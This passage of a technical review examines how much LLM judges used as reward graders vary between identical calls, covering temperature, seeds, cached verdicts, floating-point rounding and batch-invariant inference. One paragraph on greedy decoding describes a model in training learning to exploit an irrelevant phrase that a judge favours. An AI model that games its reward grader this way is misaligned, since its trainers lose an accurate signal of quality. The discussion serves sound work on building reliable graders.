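The same judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of the criteria in a sample of 100 solutions. Some of the disagreements may be the humans' mistakes. Run-to-run variance can explain only a small part of the 10.7% disagreement, because the judge disagrees with itself less than 2% of the time. Averaging more calls to this judge would therefore do little to bring it closer to the humans.

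### Ranking candidates that are nearly tied

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to study whether a language model can tell from a partial solution if the finished answer will be correct. They first required the model to give repeatable readings, and they fixed the pass marks before collecting any data. Neither of their two campaigns passed this check.

In the first campaign, the model read partial solutions to arithmetic problems at temperature 0 and answered in one token whether each would turn out correct. Zhu and Zhang used the probabilities of the possible answer tokens to rank four candidate solutions to each problem. They then compared repeated rankings from the same time window using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. They required a median of 0.90 and got 0.400. With four candidates, swapping two neighbours lowers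 the correlation to 0.8, so at least half of the rankings had to repeat exactly to pass. Moving the third-placed candidate to the top, for example, gives a correlation of 0.4.

In the second campaign, a judge ranked ten candidates in a single reply. When the researchers sent byte-identical requests again the next day, agreement was 0.78, below the required 0.99. The delay made almost no difference. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days. Median agreement at each of four providers was between 0.74 and 0.88. The request logs showed no sign of a problem, since the requests arrived, the replies had the right format, and the recorded metadata stayed the same.

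These results show that setting the temperature to 0 and sending the same request does not guarantee the same reading, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary reward grader will change its verdict. The gaps between candidates were seven orders of magnitude smaller than the measurement noise, so the candidates were almost indistinguishable, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks created a worst case. Checking whether whole rankings match is also a very sensitive test, because a single swap counts as a mismatch. Ten candidates have nine neighbouring pairs, and if each pair independently swapped places in 2.7% of repeats, only 78% of the rankings would match exactly.

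### Why the results lie so far apart

**Different definitions of agreement explain little of the gap.** The last column of the table gives the published results as the probability that two gradings of the same item disagree. Some entries are ranges because the published result doesn't show how evenly the verdicts split on an unstable item.

| Study and judge | What each verdict decides | Published result | Two gradings disagree |
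|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen3 32B on MT-Bench | Better conversation, or tie | 61.3% unanimous over 3 runs | 26–39% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?*, both judges | Better answer, or tie | Mean flip rate 13.6% | At least 18% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues' *Agentic Rubrics*, GPT-5 on Qwen3's criteria | One criterion | 9% flaky over 5 runs | 3.6–5.4% |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, gpt-oss-20b | One criterion | Agreement 0.983 over 10 runs | About 1.7% |
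| Raghavendra and colleagues' *Agentic Rubrics*, GPT-5 on Sonnet's criteria | One criterion | 2% flaky over 5 runs | 0.8–1.2% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues' *SWE Atlas*, Claude Opus 4.5 | One criterion | 99.2% unanimous over 5 runs | 0.3–0.5% |

Even on this common scale, the noisiest judge's repeated grades disagree at least fifty times as often as the steadiest judge's. The gap remains after correcting for chance agreement, with Qwen3 at an alpha of 0.563 on MT-Bench and Opus 4.5 at a kappa of 0.983.

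The share of the reward that each verdict decides matters more. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, and two gradings disagree on each criterion 1% of the time, independently of the others. The two gradings will then differ on at least one criterion 18% of the time, about the same rate as for the comparisons in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. But each changed verdict moves the reward by only 0.05, so the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.016. If one comparison decides the whole reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, an 18% disagreement rate gives a standard deviation of 0.3.

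The choice of statistic can greatly affect how noisy a judge appears. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the judge's randomness made up 44.7% of the variance in its 1–10 ratings, but the standard deviation of repeated ratings was only about 0.6 points, or 0.07 on a 0–1 scale. The percentage is high partly because the answers received very similar scores (range restriction), averaging 9.3 and 9.4 for the two models.

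**Atomic criteria probably reduce run-to-run variance, but none of the six studies tests this directly.** A direct test would require one judge to grade the same outputs many times, both criterion by criterion and as a whole. The three studies with low variance all used atomic criteria, but they also covered code and mathematics, where it is often easier to tell whether something is present. Two of the three also used much stronger judges than the comparison studies did.

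A judge can be unstable even when it answers a yes-or-no question. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had their judges decide whether summaries were factually consistent with news articles. The judges gave a single verdict, but the prompt listed five kinds of error to look for, from invented facts to missing key points. Alpha was 0.79 for Qwen3 but 0.33 for Llama. An operator who replaces a vague overall judgement with one pass-or-fail question may therefore gain very little stability.

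Raghavendra and colleagues' *Agentic Rubrics* comes closest to isolating the effect of the criteria, because its comparison of rubric writers kept the judge, the number of calls and the verdict format the same. The researchers attribute the low flakiness to their instruction that criteria be atomic and self-contained, and conclude that stronger models write steadier ones. The difference is in that direction but small, at 2 flaky criteria against 9. If the two sets were equally stable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, and somewhat more often if criteria from the same task tend to be flaky together. Both sets were also meant to be atomic, so the comparison tests how well a model writes such criteria and doesn't show whether they are steadier than overall judgements.

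Even with the same judge and scale, consistency also depends on the quality being rated. In another of Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek distillation were quite consistent on coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent on fluency. Some of that difference could be an artefact of alpha, which falls when most items get nearly the same score.

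**Borderline outputs produce most of the flips.** In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, and those eight accounted for about three quarters of its flips. The paper's evidence that harder questions cause more instability is circular, because it defines a "hard" question as one with a flip rate of at least 10%. It reports a mean flip rate of 23.6% on hard questions and 2.9% on "easy" ones.

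Only two questions appear on both judges' lists of eight, about as many as two random lists would share. At least in this small sample, whether a pair is borderline seems to depend on the judge as well as the answers. An operator who changes judges should collect new borderline outputs, because the old ones may be easy for the new judge.

Zhu and Zhang tested clear differences more directly by planting errors of known size in solutions. Over 3,060 judgements, the model's ability to separate the solutions depended on the type of error, not its size. So an output that looks much worse to the operator can still be borderline for the judge. The three studies of single criteria don't report how many of their outputs were close calls, and their judges might have been less steady on a harder set.

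**Stronger judges may be steadier, but the evidence is mixed.** Haldar and Hockenmaier gave three judges the same items, and Qwen3 was the most consistent on both MT-Bench and the factual check. They suggest that newer and larger models do better. Size can't explain Qwen3's lead, because Llama was the least consistent on both and has 70 billion parameters to Qwen3's 32 billion. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek distillation are also reasoning models, while Llama is not, so the models differ in too many ways to attribute the result to any one difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the newer judge was no more stable than the older one. A small judge can also be very repeatable when the criteria suit it, as gpt-oss-20b was.

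Difficulty may affect weak judges more than strong ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. On JudgeBench, which is harder than MT-Bench, the rate rose at least 2.4-fold for three judges but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is only indirect evidence about run-to-run variance, because a judge could be sensitive to order yet give the same verdict every time it sees the answers in the same order.

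A few thousand calls are enough to test whether atomic criteria make a particular grader more reliable. The operator has the same judge grade one set of saved rollouts ten times with the full rubric and ten times with a single overall rating, then rescales both rewards to 0–1. The operator should compare the two formats' reliability within groups, because a format that barely distinguishes the rollouts would also look stable.

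## Sampling temperature, seeds and cached verdicts

Lowering the temperature is the easiest way to make a judge more repeatable, since it requires changing only one setting and adds no calls. It usually removes much of the run-to-run variance, but it also turns some random error into consistent error, which is harder to detect and which training can reinforce.

### How temperature changes a verdict

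If the judge gives token i the logit aᵢ, the serving software draws that token with probability

p(i) = exp(aᵢ / T) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(aⱼ / T))

where T is the temperature. When "pass" and "fail" are the only possible verdicts, the probability of a pass is 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T)), where g is the logit of "pass" minus the logit of "fail". Only the ratio g / T matters, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap between the logits.

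| Temperature | Pass probability, gap of 1 | Two calls disagree, gap of 1 | Pass probability, gap of 0.2 | Two calls disagree, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 39% | 0.55 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.57 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 21% | 0.60 | 48% |
| 0.1 | Almost 1 | Under 0.1% | 0.88 | 21% |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | Never | 1 | Never |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 nearly halves the disagreement for the output with a gap of 1 but barely changes it for the output with a gap of 0.2. Borderline outputs produce most of the flips, so a moderate cut in temperature can leave much of the noise.

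Temperature also changes the average reward. The output with a gap of 1 averages 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5, while an output with a gap of −1 drops from 0.27 to 0.12. Pass rates measured at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

### Reasoning before the verdict

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the software applies the same formula to every token of the reasoning. Suppose the judge's reply opens by praising the formula in the answer with probability 0.73 and by noting a missing warning with probability 0.27. The judge then passes the answer 98% of the time after the first opening and 5% after the second. The overall pass probability is still about 0.73, but about 86% of the variance now comes from which opening is sampled. Lowering the temperature for the verdict token alone would remove very little of the total variance.

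Li, Sleem and colleagues state in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) that temperature never changes which verdict is most probable. This is true for a judge that answers immediately, but when a judge reasons first, greedy decoding can give the less probable verdict. For example, if the judge's reasoning has one possible opening with probability 0.4 that leads to a fail, and two with probability 0.3 each that lead to a pass, sampling at temperature 1 passes the output 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always follows the most probable opening, so it fails the output every time.

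Li and colleagues also measured the effect of reasoning. They had two open-weight judges, Qwen3-Next 80B and Gemma 3 27B, grade answers to 350 questions from MT-Bench and 150 from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. They ran each condition ten times with different seeds and counted how often successive runs gave the same verdict. The table shows their results averaged over both judges, both question sets and three grading formats.

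| Temperature | Same verdict, no reasoning | Same verdict, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 93% |
| 1 | 91% | 85% |
| 3 | 78% | 65% |

Reasoning lowered consistency in all twelve combinations at each temperature. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the effect of temperature, but this is clear only at very high settings. As temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, consistency fell by about 6 points without reasoning and 7 with it. Parsing failures may explain part of the gap between the two prompts. Even at 0.01, Qwen3-Next gave no usable verdict in 25% of its reasoned comparisons on MMLU-Pro, while the prompt without reasoning had almost no failures.

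Consistency also depended heavily on the grading format. On MT-Bench without reasoning, raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1 lowered Gemma's consistency only from 1.00 to 0.99 when it compared two answers directly. Consistency fell from 0.98 to 0.87 when the winner depended on scores out of ten, probably because a one-point change in either score can create or break a tie.

Temperature had little effect on whether the verdicts were right. On MT-Bench, agreement with human raters changed by at most 0.02 between temperatures 0.01 and 1 in each of the twelve conditions. Li and colleagues still call high temperatures "essential" when a judge must reason deeply, partly because individual replies looked more thorough. Their agreement figures do not support this, since raising the temperature to 1 increased agreement by at most 0.01 on either question set.

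### How much variance comes from the temperature setting

*LLM Judges as Raters* audited essay scoring at a temperature of 0.7 and found that repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. When 11 of the judges regraded 125 essays at temperature 0, this repeat variance fell by between 38% and 100%, with one judge becoming fully deterministic. It fell by 44–61% for the mid-priced and premium judges, so roughly half of their variance remained. Temperature changed the spread of the scores much more than their average, which moved by no more than 9 points for any judge.

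A smaller test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows a steeper decline. A judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of its repeated scores was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. The rank correlation between the judge's mean scores and the responses' known levels stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures, which the paper cites as evidence that the judge preserves rankings despite the noise. This is weak evidence that rankings would hold up in reward grading, because the responses came from three widely separated levels and the correlation used averages of five scores, whereas GRPO usually compares single scores of similar outputs.

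In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The test at temperature 0 made ten calls per question instead of 50, which slightly understates flip rates on borderline questions and so exaggerates the drop.

The paper attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences between API calls, but the order of the answers could explain most of them. The temperature test appears to have shuffled the two answers on each trial, as the main protocol did. If so, a deterministic judge whose verdict depended only on the order would have an average flip rate of 38% over ten trials. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 mini changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and its flip rate on those seven averaged about 33%, close to the rate expected from order alone.

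A grader can also run at a high temperature without its operator knowing. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool set neither a temperature nor a seed for its judge, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some items near the pass mark disagreed up to about half the time. Tamba then tried several sampling settings with models from two providers. Even under greedy decoding, which allows only the most probable token, one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict. Because these items were chosen for being borderline, the result doesn't show how often verdicts change on ordinary outputs.

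### Judges without a temperature or seed setting

Some recent judges do not let the operator choose a temperature. Tamba reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the setting. The result of sending a temperature anyway depends on the service that handles the request. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Opus 4.7 requests with a temperature are accepted but the setting has no effect. The forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* describes a user of the code editor Cursor who got an error when the editor sent a temperature to the same model on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The error is better, because an operator whose setting is ignored may believe that the judge is running greedily when it is still sampling.

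Other Anthropic models differ. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention requests that set a non-default temperature for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model evidently still accepts one. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and a request to disable the reasoning returns an error. An operator can shorten or lengthen the reasoning but can't get a verdict without it.

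Whether a judge's seed can be set depends on the serving platform as well as the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* called its 12 judges through Bedrock, which offered no seed setting, even though some of the judges were open-weight models. An operator who serves an open-weight judge directly can control both temperature and seed, as Li and colleagues did.

Operators can test whether a temperature setting works by sending the judge one borderline output 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the replies vary just as much at both, the setting probably has no effect. The test is worth repeating whenever the model version or platform changes.

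### What greedy decoding costs

Suppose a judge passes one output with probability 0.55 and a nearly identical one with probability 0.45. Under sampling, their average rewards differ by 0.1. If the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, greedy decoding gives the first output 1 and the second 0 on every call. This removes the variance but makes the difference in reward ten times as large as the difference in pass probability. Greedy decoding also gives an output with a pass probability of 0.99 the same reward as the one at 0.55, so training does not reward improvement from one to the other.

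GRPO passes this exaggeration on to the model. In a group with four outputs of each kind, greedy verdicts always give one kind an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Sampled verdicts also give each output a large advantage, but its sign varies between groups, so the averages over many groups are only about +0.1 and −0.1.

Suppose a judge passes one output with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45. Greedy decoding always passes the first and fails the second. Whether this helps or harms depends on why the judge favours the first output. If that output is better, greedy decoding always ranks the pair correctly, while two independent sampled verdicts reverse the ranking 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45). If the judge favours it because of an irrelevant phrase, sampling rewards the phrase slightly on average, while greedy decoding rewards it fully in every such pair. The model in training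 can then learn to use the phrase, and repeated greedy calls to the judge would not reveal the problem.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this kind of hidden error "fixed randomness". They argue that a deterministic setting makes one possible output repeatable without making it representative of the judge's distribution. This describes a fixed seed exactly. It fits greedy decoding less well, because greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. Both raise the same practical worry, that one reply stands in for everything the judge might have written.

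In one test of the effect of seeds, three small judges each chose the best of five answers to 55 questions, 100 times per question, with only the seed changed. Reliability was exactly 1 at temperature 0, which shows only that each judge repeated its choices. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, reliability was between 0.42 and 0.80, but these figures are hard to interpret. Reliability did not fall steadily as temperature rose, and for Llama 3 8B on one question set it rose from 0.66 to 0.71. The coefficient used, McDonald's omega, is meant for numerical scores, but the verdicts were letters with no natural order. Omega also describes the combined result of all 100 repeats instead of a single call.

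*Reliability without Validity* found that two widely used judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 at temperature 0 but strongly favoured one of the two answer positions. Lower temperatures don't remove other contradictions either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge's contradictions over the same pair of answers at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On the harder test set, the measure stayed between 0.378 and 0.379.

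Flips can be useful information. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models as safety evaluators, found that verdicts changed between runs at temperature 0. Small numerical differences can change a verdict only when the judge's logits for the two choices are almost equal, so the paper argues that a flip may mean the judge scores the two answers as about equally safe. A grader that always returns the same winner gives the training process no information about that near-tie.

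### Fixed seeds and cached verdicts

A seed determines which random numbers the software uses to pick tokens. If a judge gives its verdict immediately and the probability of "pass" is 0.73, the software can draw a number between 0 and 1 and return "pass" if the number is below 0.73. If a fixed seed always produces 0.80, the graded output fails on every call, although it would pass about 73% of the time with fresh seeds.

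At temperature 0.25, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty calculated the agreement among their three judges separately for each of the 100 repeats. Half of the values lay between 0.395 and 0.469, but the full range was 0.167 to 1. A researcher who had fixed the seeds would have found only one of these values, and rerunning the experiment would have appeared to confirm it.

If every rollout uses the same seed and the judge gives its verdict immediately, the random number used to sample the verdict acts as a shared pass mark. A draw of 0.80 passes every output with a pass probability above 0.80 and fails the rest, which is stricter than greedy decoding's pass mark of 0.5. Using one seed throughout training would keep that arbitrary pass mark from changing.

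In theory, it is better to share a seed within each group and change it between groups. The average rewards in the earlier example would return to 0.55 and 0.45, and the output at 0.45 could never pass when the output at 0.55 failed. Most of this benefit disappears when the judge reasons before giving its verdict, because the same random numbers then pick different words in each reply.

A verdict cache stores the judge's reply and returns it when the grader sends an identical request. This saves money and guarantees that identical rollouts in a group get the same reward.

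Caching verdicts becomes a problem when the same output recurs later in training. If the judge passes an output with probability 0.7 and grades it afresh ten times, the average reward will usually be near 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. With a cache, the first verdict decides all ten rewards, so there is a 30% chance that they will all be 0. Long answers rarely recur word for word, so this matters mainly for short outputs and for models that have begun to repeat themselves. Clearing the cache after each training step still gives identical rollouts in a group the same reward, without preserving an unlucky verdict for the rest of the run.

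Unlike a verdict cache, the prompt caching that many model providers offer reuses the model's internal calculations for a repeated opening, such as a long rubric, but the judge still samples a new reply.

### When repeatability is worth the price

When one verdict is much more likely than the other, greedy decoding barely changes the average reward. With a logit gap of 5 in favor of passing, the pass probability is 0.993 at temperature 1 and 1 under greedy decoding, so the average reward changes by less than 0.01.

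Greedy decoding also has a statistical advantage when the grader can make only one call per output. If the target is the judge's own average verdict, the expected squared error at a pass probability of 0.55 is 0.25 for one sampled verdict and 0.20 for a greedy one. At 0.9, it is 0.09 for the sampled verdict and 0.01 for the greedy one. Averaging sampled verdicts gives a lower error than greedy decoding with at least two calls at 0.55, or ten at 0.9. These figures assume that the judge gives its verdict immediately, without reasoning first, so that greedy decoding returns the more probable verdict.

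This argument is weaker for training, which uses thousands of verdicts. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, while a greedy judge repeats the same mistake on similar outputs. None of the temperature comparisons above involved training a model on the verdicts, so they don't show which effect is larger in practice.

Repeatability helps an operator debug or review a grader. If a reward changes after someone edits the rubric or the parsing code, a repeatable judge makes it much easier to tell whether the edit caused the change. Saving the judge's original replies is safer still, because the operator can rerun the parsing code on them without calling the judge again.

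When a judge answers immediately and the serving software returns token probabilities, the grader can avoid the choice between random and fixed error by using the pass probability as the reward. The two borderline outputs then get rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 on every call, apart from small numerical differences. This does not work for a judge that reasons before giving its verdict.

For other graders, the operator can use the saved rollouts to check how much information greedy decoding loses, by comparing each rollout's greedy verdict with its average over about ten sampled calls. If few rollouts have averages between 0.3 and 0.7 and the greedy verdict nearly always matches the majority, greedy decoding loses little. If many rollouts fall in that range, greedy decoding will turn the judge's slight leanings into full-sized rewards, and the operator should check a sample of those verdicts against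 human labels before training on them.

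## Numerical differences between identical calls, and batch-invariant inference

On most servers, a judge sometimes gives different replies to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. The logits change slightly from call to call because the server adds up the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. Batch-invariant inference keeps that order constant. Operators who run an open-weight judge on their own servers can switch it on, though it usually slows inference substantially. Customers of a hosted judge depend on the provider to do so.

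### How server load changes the logits

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only 7 bits of each number's fraction. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so any result in that range rounds to a multiple of 0.0625.

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a routine adds 8, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, rounding to bfloat16 after each addition. Working from left to right, it gets 8 every time, because 8.03 rounds down to 8. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 8, the second gives 0.06, and the total of 8.06 rounds up to 8.0625. GPU routines usually keep running sums in a more precise format and round only the final result, so most discrepancies are much smaller than this one. But even a tiny discrepancy changes the rounded result when the exact sum is almost halfway between two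 bfloat16 numbers.

Servers process many requests together in a batch because handling them one at a time would leave most of a GPU idle. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the size of the batch can set the order in which a request's numbers are added, even though the numbers themselves stay the same. When the batch contains one request, the routine splits each sum between two of the GPU's processors, which add one pair of numbers each and then combine the results. When it contains four requests, each processor adds whole rows from left to right, because there is enough work to keep both busy.

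The batch size depends on how many other requests have arrived and how many are still unfinished. A judge call with the same prompt, weights and settings can therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

### Why thread timing is the wrong explanation

A common explanation for numerical differences between identical calls is the timing of threads, the thousands of small tasks that a GPU runs in parallel. In this account, threads finish in an unpredictable order, so their results get added in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, repeat this explanation, although their experiments vary the batch size and the hardware.

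Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, shows that thread timing isn't the main cause of these differences. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time, even though the threads ran in parallel. Some GPU routines let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, but the calculations that produce a language model's output rarely use them. In another of the post's tests, multiplying a single row on its own gave a different result for that row than multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, but each calculation gave the same result when repeated.

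If a server received exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would return the same replies. But other traffic is unpredictable, so the batches and the replies can vary. Servers that run on other kinds of processor have the same problem.

Ten identical calls sent one after another to an idle server will probably give ten identical greedy replies, because the server processes each in a batch of one. The same judge may give different replies to identical calls during training, when hundreds of calls arrive at once. The measurement procedure described earlier therefore spreads its calls over different server loads.

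### When a rounding difference flips a verdict

Suppose a judge answers immediately, with logits of 12.0625 for "pass" and 12 for "fail", which give "pass" a probability of 0.516. If a different order of addition lowers the "pass" logit by one rounding step, the two are tied. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the sampler in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, breaks such ties by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If that token is "fail", the rounding step reverses the verdict.

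Shifts of this size occur in practice. Yuan and colleagues show the top candidate tokens at a point where two greedy runs of the same prompt diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, both had about 46.6%, with "have" very slightly ahead. The gap between their logits was 0.125 in the first run, or two rounding steps for logits between 8 and 16, and almost zero in the second.

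A gap of 0.125 corresponds to a pass probability of 0.53. For a judge that answers immediately, shifts of this size would flip greedy verdicts only on outputs whose pass probability is within about three percentage points of one half. When sampling at temperature 1, one rounding step of 0.0625 changes the pass probability by at most 1.6 percentage points, which is negligible compared with the randomness of the draw.

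When a grader's pass probability is used as the reward, normalization can magnify small numerical differences. Suppose a group contains several identical short answers, and the server grades them in different batches. One might get 0.500 and the others 0.516. If the rest of the group scores about the same, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that difference into full-sized advantages. Grading each distinct answer once and reusing its score for the duplicates avoids this.

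A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can diverge between runs at any near-tie along the way. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, an immediate one-token verdict would change 0.1% of the time, but a reply with 500 tokens of reasoning would diverge 39% of the time. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again at six requests per second. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it most diverged again almost immediately.

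Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

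Since Queens is part of New York City, that first difference didn't change the answer. For a judge, the important question is how often a different text changes the verdict. The closest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two models answer the 1,319 grade-school problems of the GSM8K test set with greedy decoding, at three levels of server load.

| Model | Problems where the text changed with load | Problems where the final answer changed |
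|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Most changes in wording were therefore harmless. Each model's accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 points between loads, so the changed answers would not have been visible in its average score. Both models got about 94% of the problems right, which suggests that few were borderline for them. A judge grading many borderline outputs could easily change its verdict more often.

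### Expert routing and hardware changes

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the router chooses. The token then goes through different weights, so a small numerical difference can become a large one.

Other requests can also affect the routing directly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take, so the experts available to one request may depend on which others are in the batch. Fixing the order of addition does not remove this dependence, because the other requests change the calculation itself. Systems without such limits avoid the problem.

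Changing the hardware or software also changes the order in which numbers are added. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. More than 90% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point with bfloat16, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics test, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the bfloat16 runs and zero across the 32-bit runs. The test has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. A model of similar size that does not write long reasoning had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in bfloat16, which fits the idea that long reasoning gives small numerical differences more chances to change the answer.

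A hardware or software change, unlike a change in load, can cause a lasting shift in a judge's verdicts from one day to the next. In the analysis of variance described earlier, this shift would appear as a day effect or an output-by-day effect. An operator who sees only the model's name may not know about the change.

Running the judge with 32-bit numbers makes all these differences much rarer, including those between types of GPU. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about a millionth apart, so two logits have to be almost exactly equal for rounding to reverse their order. According to Yuan and colleagues, 32-bit inference doubles both memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and fewer than 3.4% of answers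 diverged.

### Making the routines batch-invariant

Higher precision makes the differences between identical calls smaller. Batch-invariant routines always add a request's numbers in the same order, which removes the differences caused by batching. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three operations that need changing because each adds up long lists of numbers.

**Normalisation** rescales the numbers that represent a token, which requires the sum of their squares. The standard routine gives each token to one processor, so the order of addition stays the same however large the batch grows. With a very small batch, some processors would be idle, so a fast routine splits each sum between several of them, which changes the order. The batch-invariant version never splits a sum. This leaves some processors idle on small batches, but those finish quickly anyway.

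**Matrix multiplication** normally divides its result into tiles and gives each tile to one processor. Small batches produce too few tiles to keep every processor busy, so fast routines split each tile's sums or use GPU instructions designed for smaller tiles, which may add in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, it was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues found the same lab's routine 63% slower, at 194 trillion operations per second against 527 trillion for the standard library.

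**Attention**, which combines information from all the earlier tokens, is harder to make batch-invariant. The model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token may need a sum over thousands of earlier ones. For a long prompt, this would be very slow unless the sum were split across processors. A standard routine might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when it needs four processors, but the boundaries would change with the number of pieces. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece instead of the number. With a size of 256, it always divides the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of load.

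Attention must also give the same result whether or not the server has stored part of the prompt from an earlier call. This matters for judges because their prompts often share a long rubric. Suppose a routine works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 of a prompt's 128 tokens are already stored. Handling the stored and new tokens separately takes five blocks, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, while a fresh prompt takes four. The fix is to put all the tokens in one continuous layout before the calculation starts.

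Servers also break long prompts into chunks, and the chunk boundaries can depend on which other requests are waiting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which introduced SGLang's deterministic mode in September 2025, describes moving these boundaries to multiples of the fixed piece size so that no piece is split.

With all three operations changed, Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test and got 1,000 identical replies.

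### What the deterministic modes cost

SGLang and vLLM, another popular open-source serving program, now both have modes built on this approach. Published estimates of the cost vary widely.

| Source | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens from Qwen3 8B in modified vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS | 256 requests to Qwen3 8B in SGLang | 34% longer on average |
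| Gond and colleagues | 4,096 requests to Llama 3.1 8B in SGLang | 24–36% lower throughput |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang | 56% lower throughput |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three large mixture-of-experts models in vLLM | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B-A3B in both programs | About 1.6 to 10 times the delay per token |

Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention routine reduced this to 42 seconds. The lab describes its code as largely unoptimised. The longest delays in Xin and colleagues' tests occurred on overloaded servers with growing queues, so they overstate the slowdown on a server with spare capacity.

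The 56% throughput loss often associated with LLM-42 comes from SGLang's deterministic mode, which that paper set out to improve on. Ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second in total, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh request needed a deterministic reply, SGLang used slower routines for the whole batch, and throughput fell to about 415. An operator who runs the judge in this mode on the same server as other work would slow down all of it.

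On a dedicated judge server, how much batch-invariant inference slows training depends on the share of training time spent grading. If judge calls take a fifth of the time and become 1.6 times slower, the slowdown in Thinking Machines Lab's test, training takes 12% longer. If they take more than half of the time, as in Ahmadi and colleagues' runs, the same slowdown makes training take at least 30% longer.

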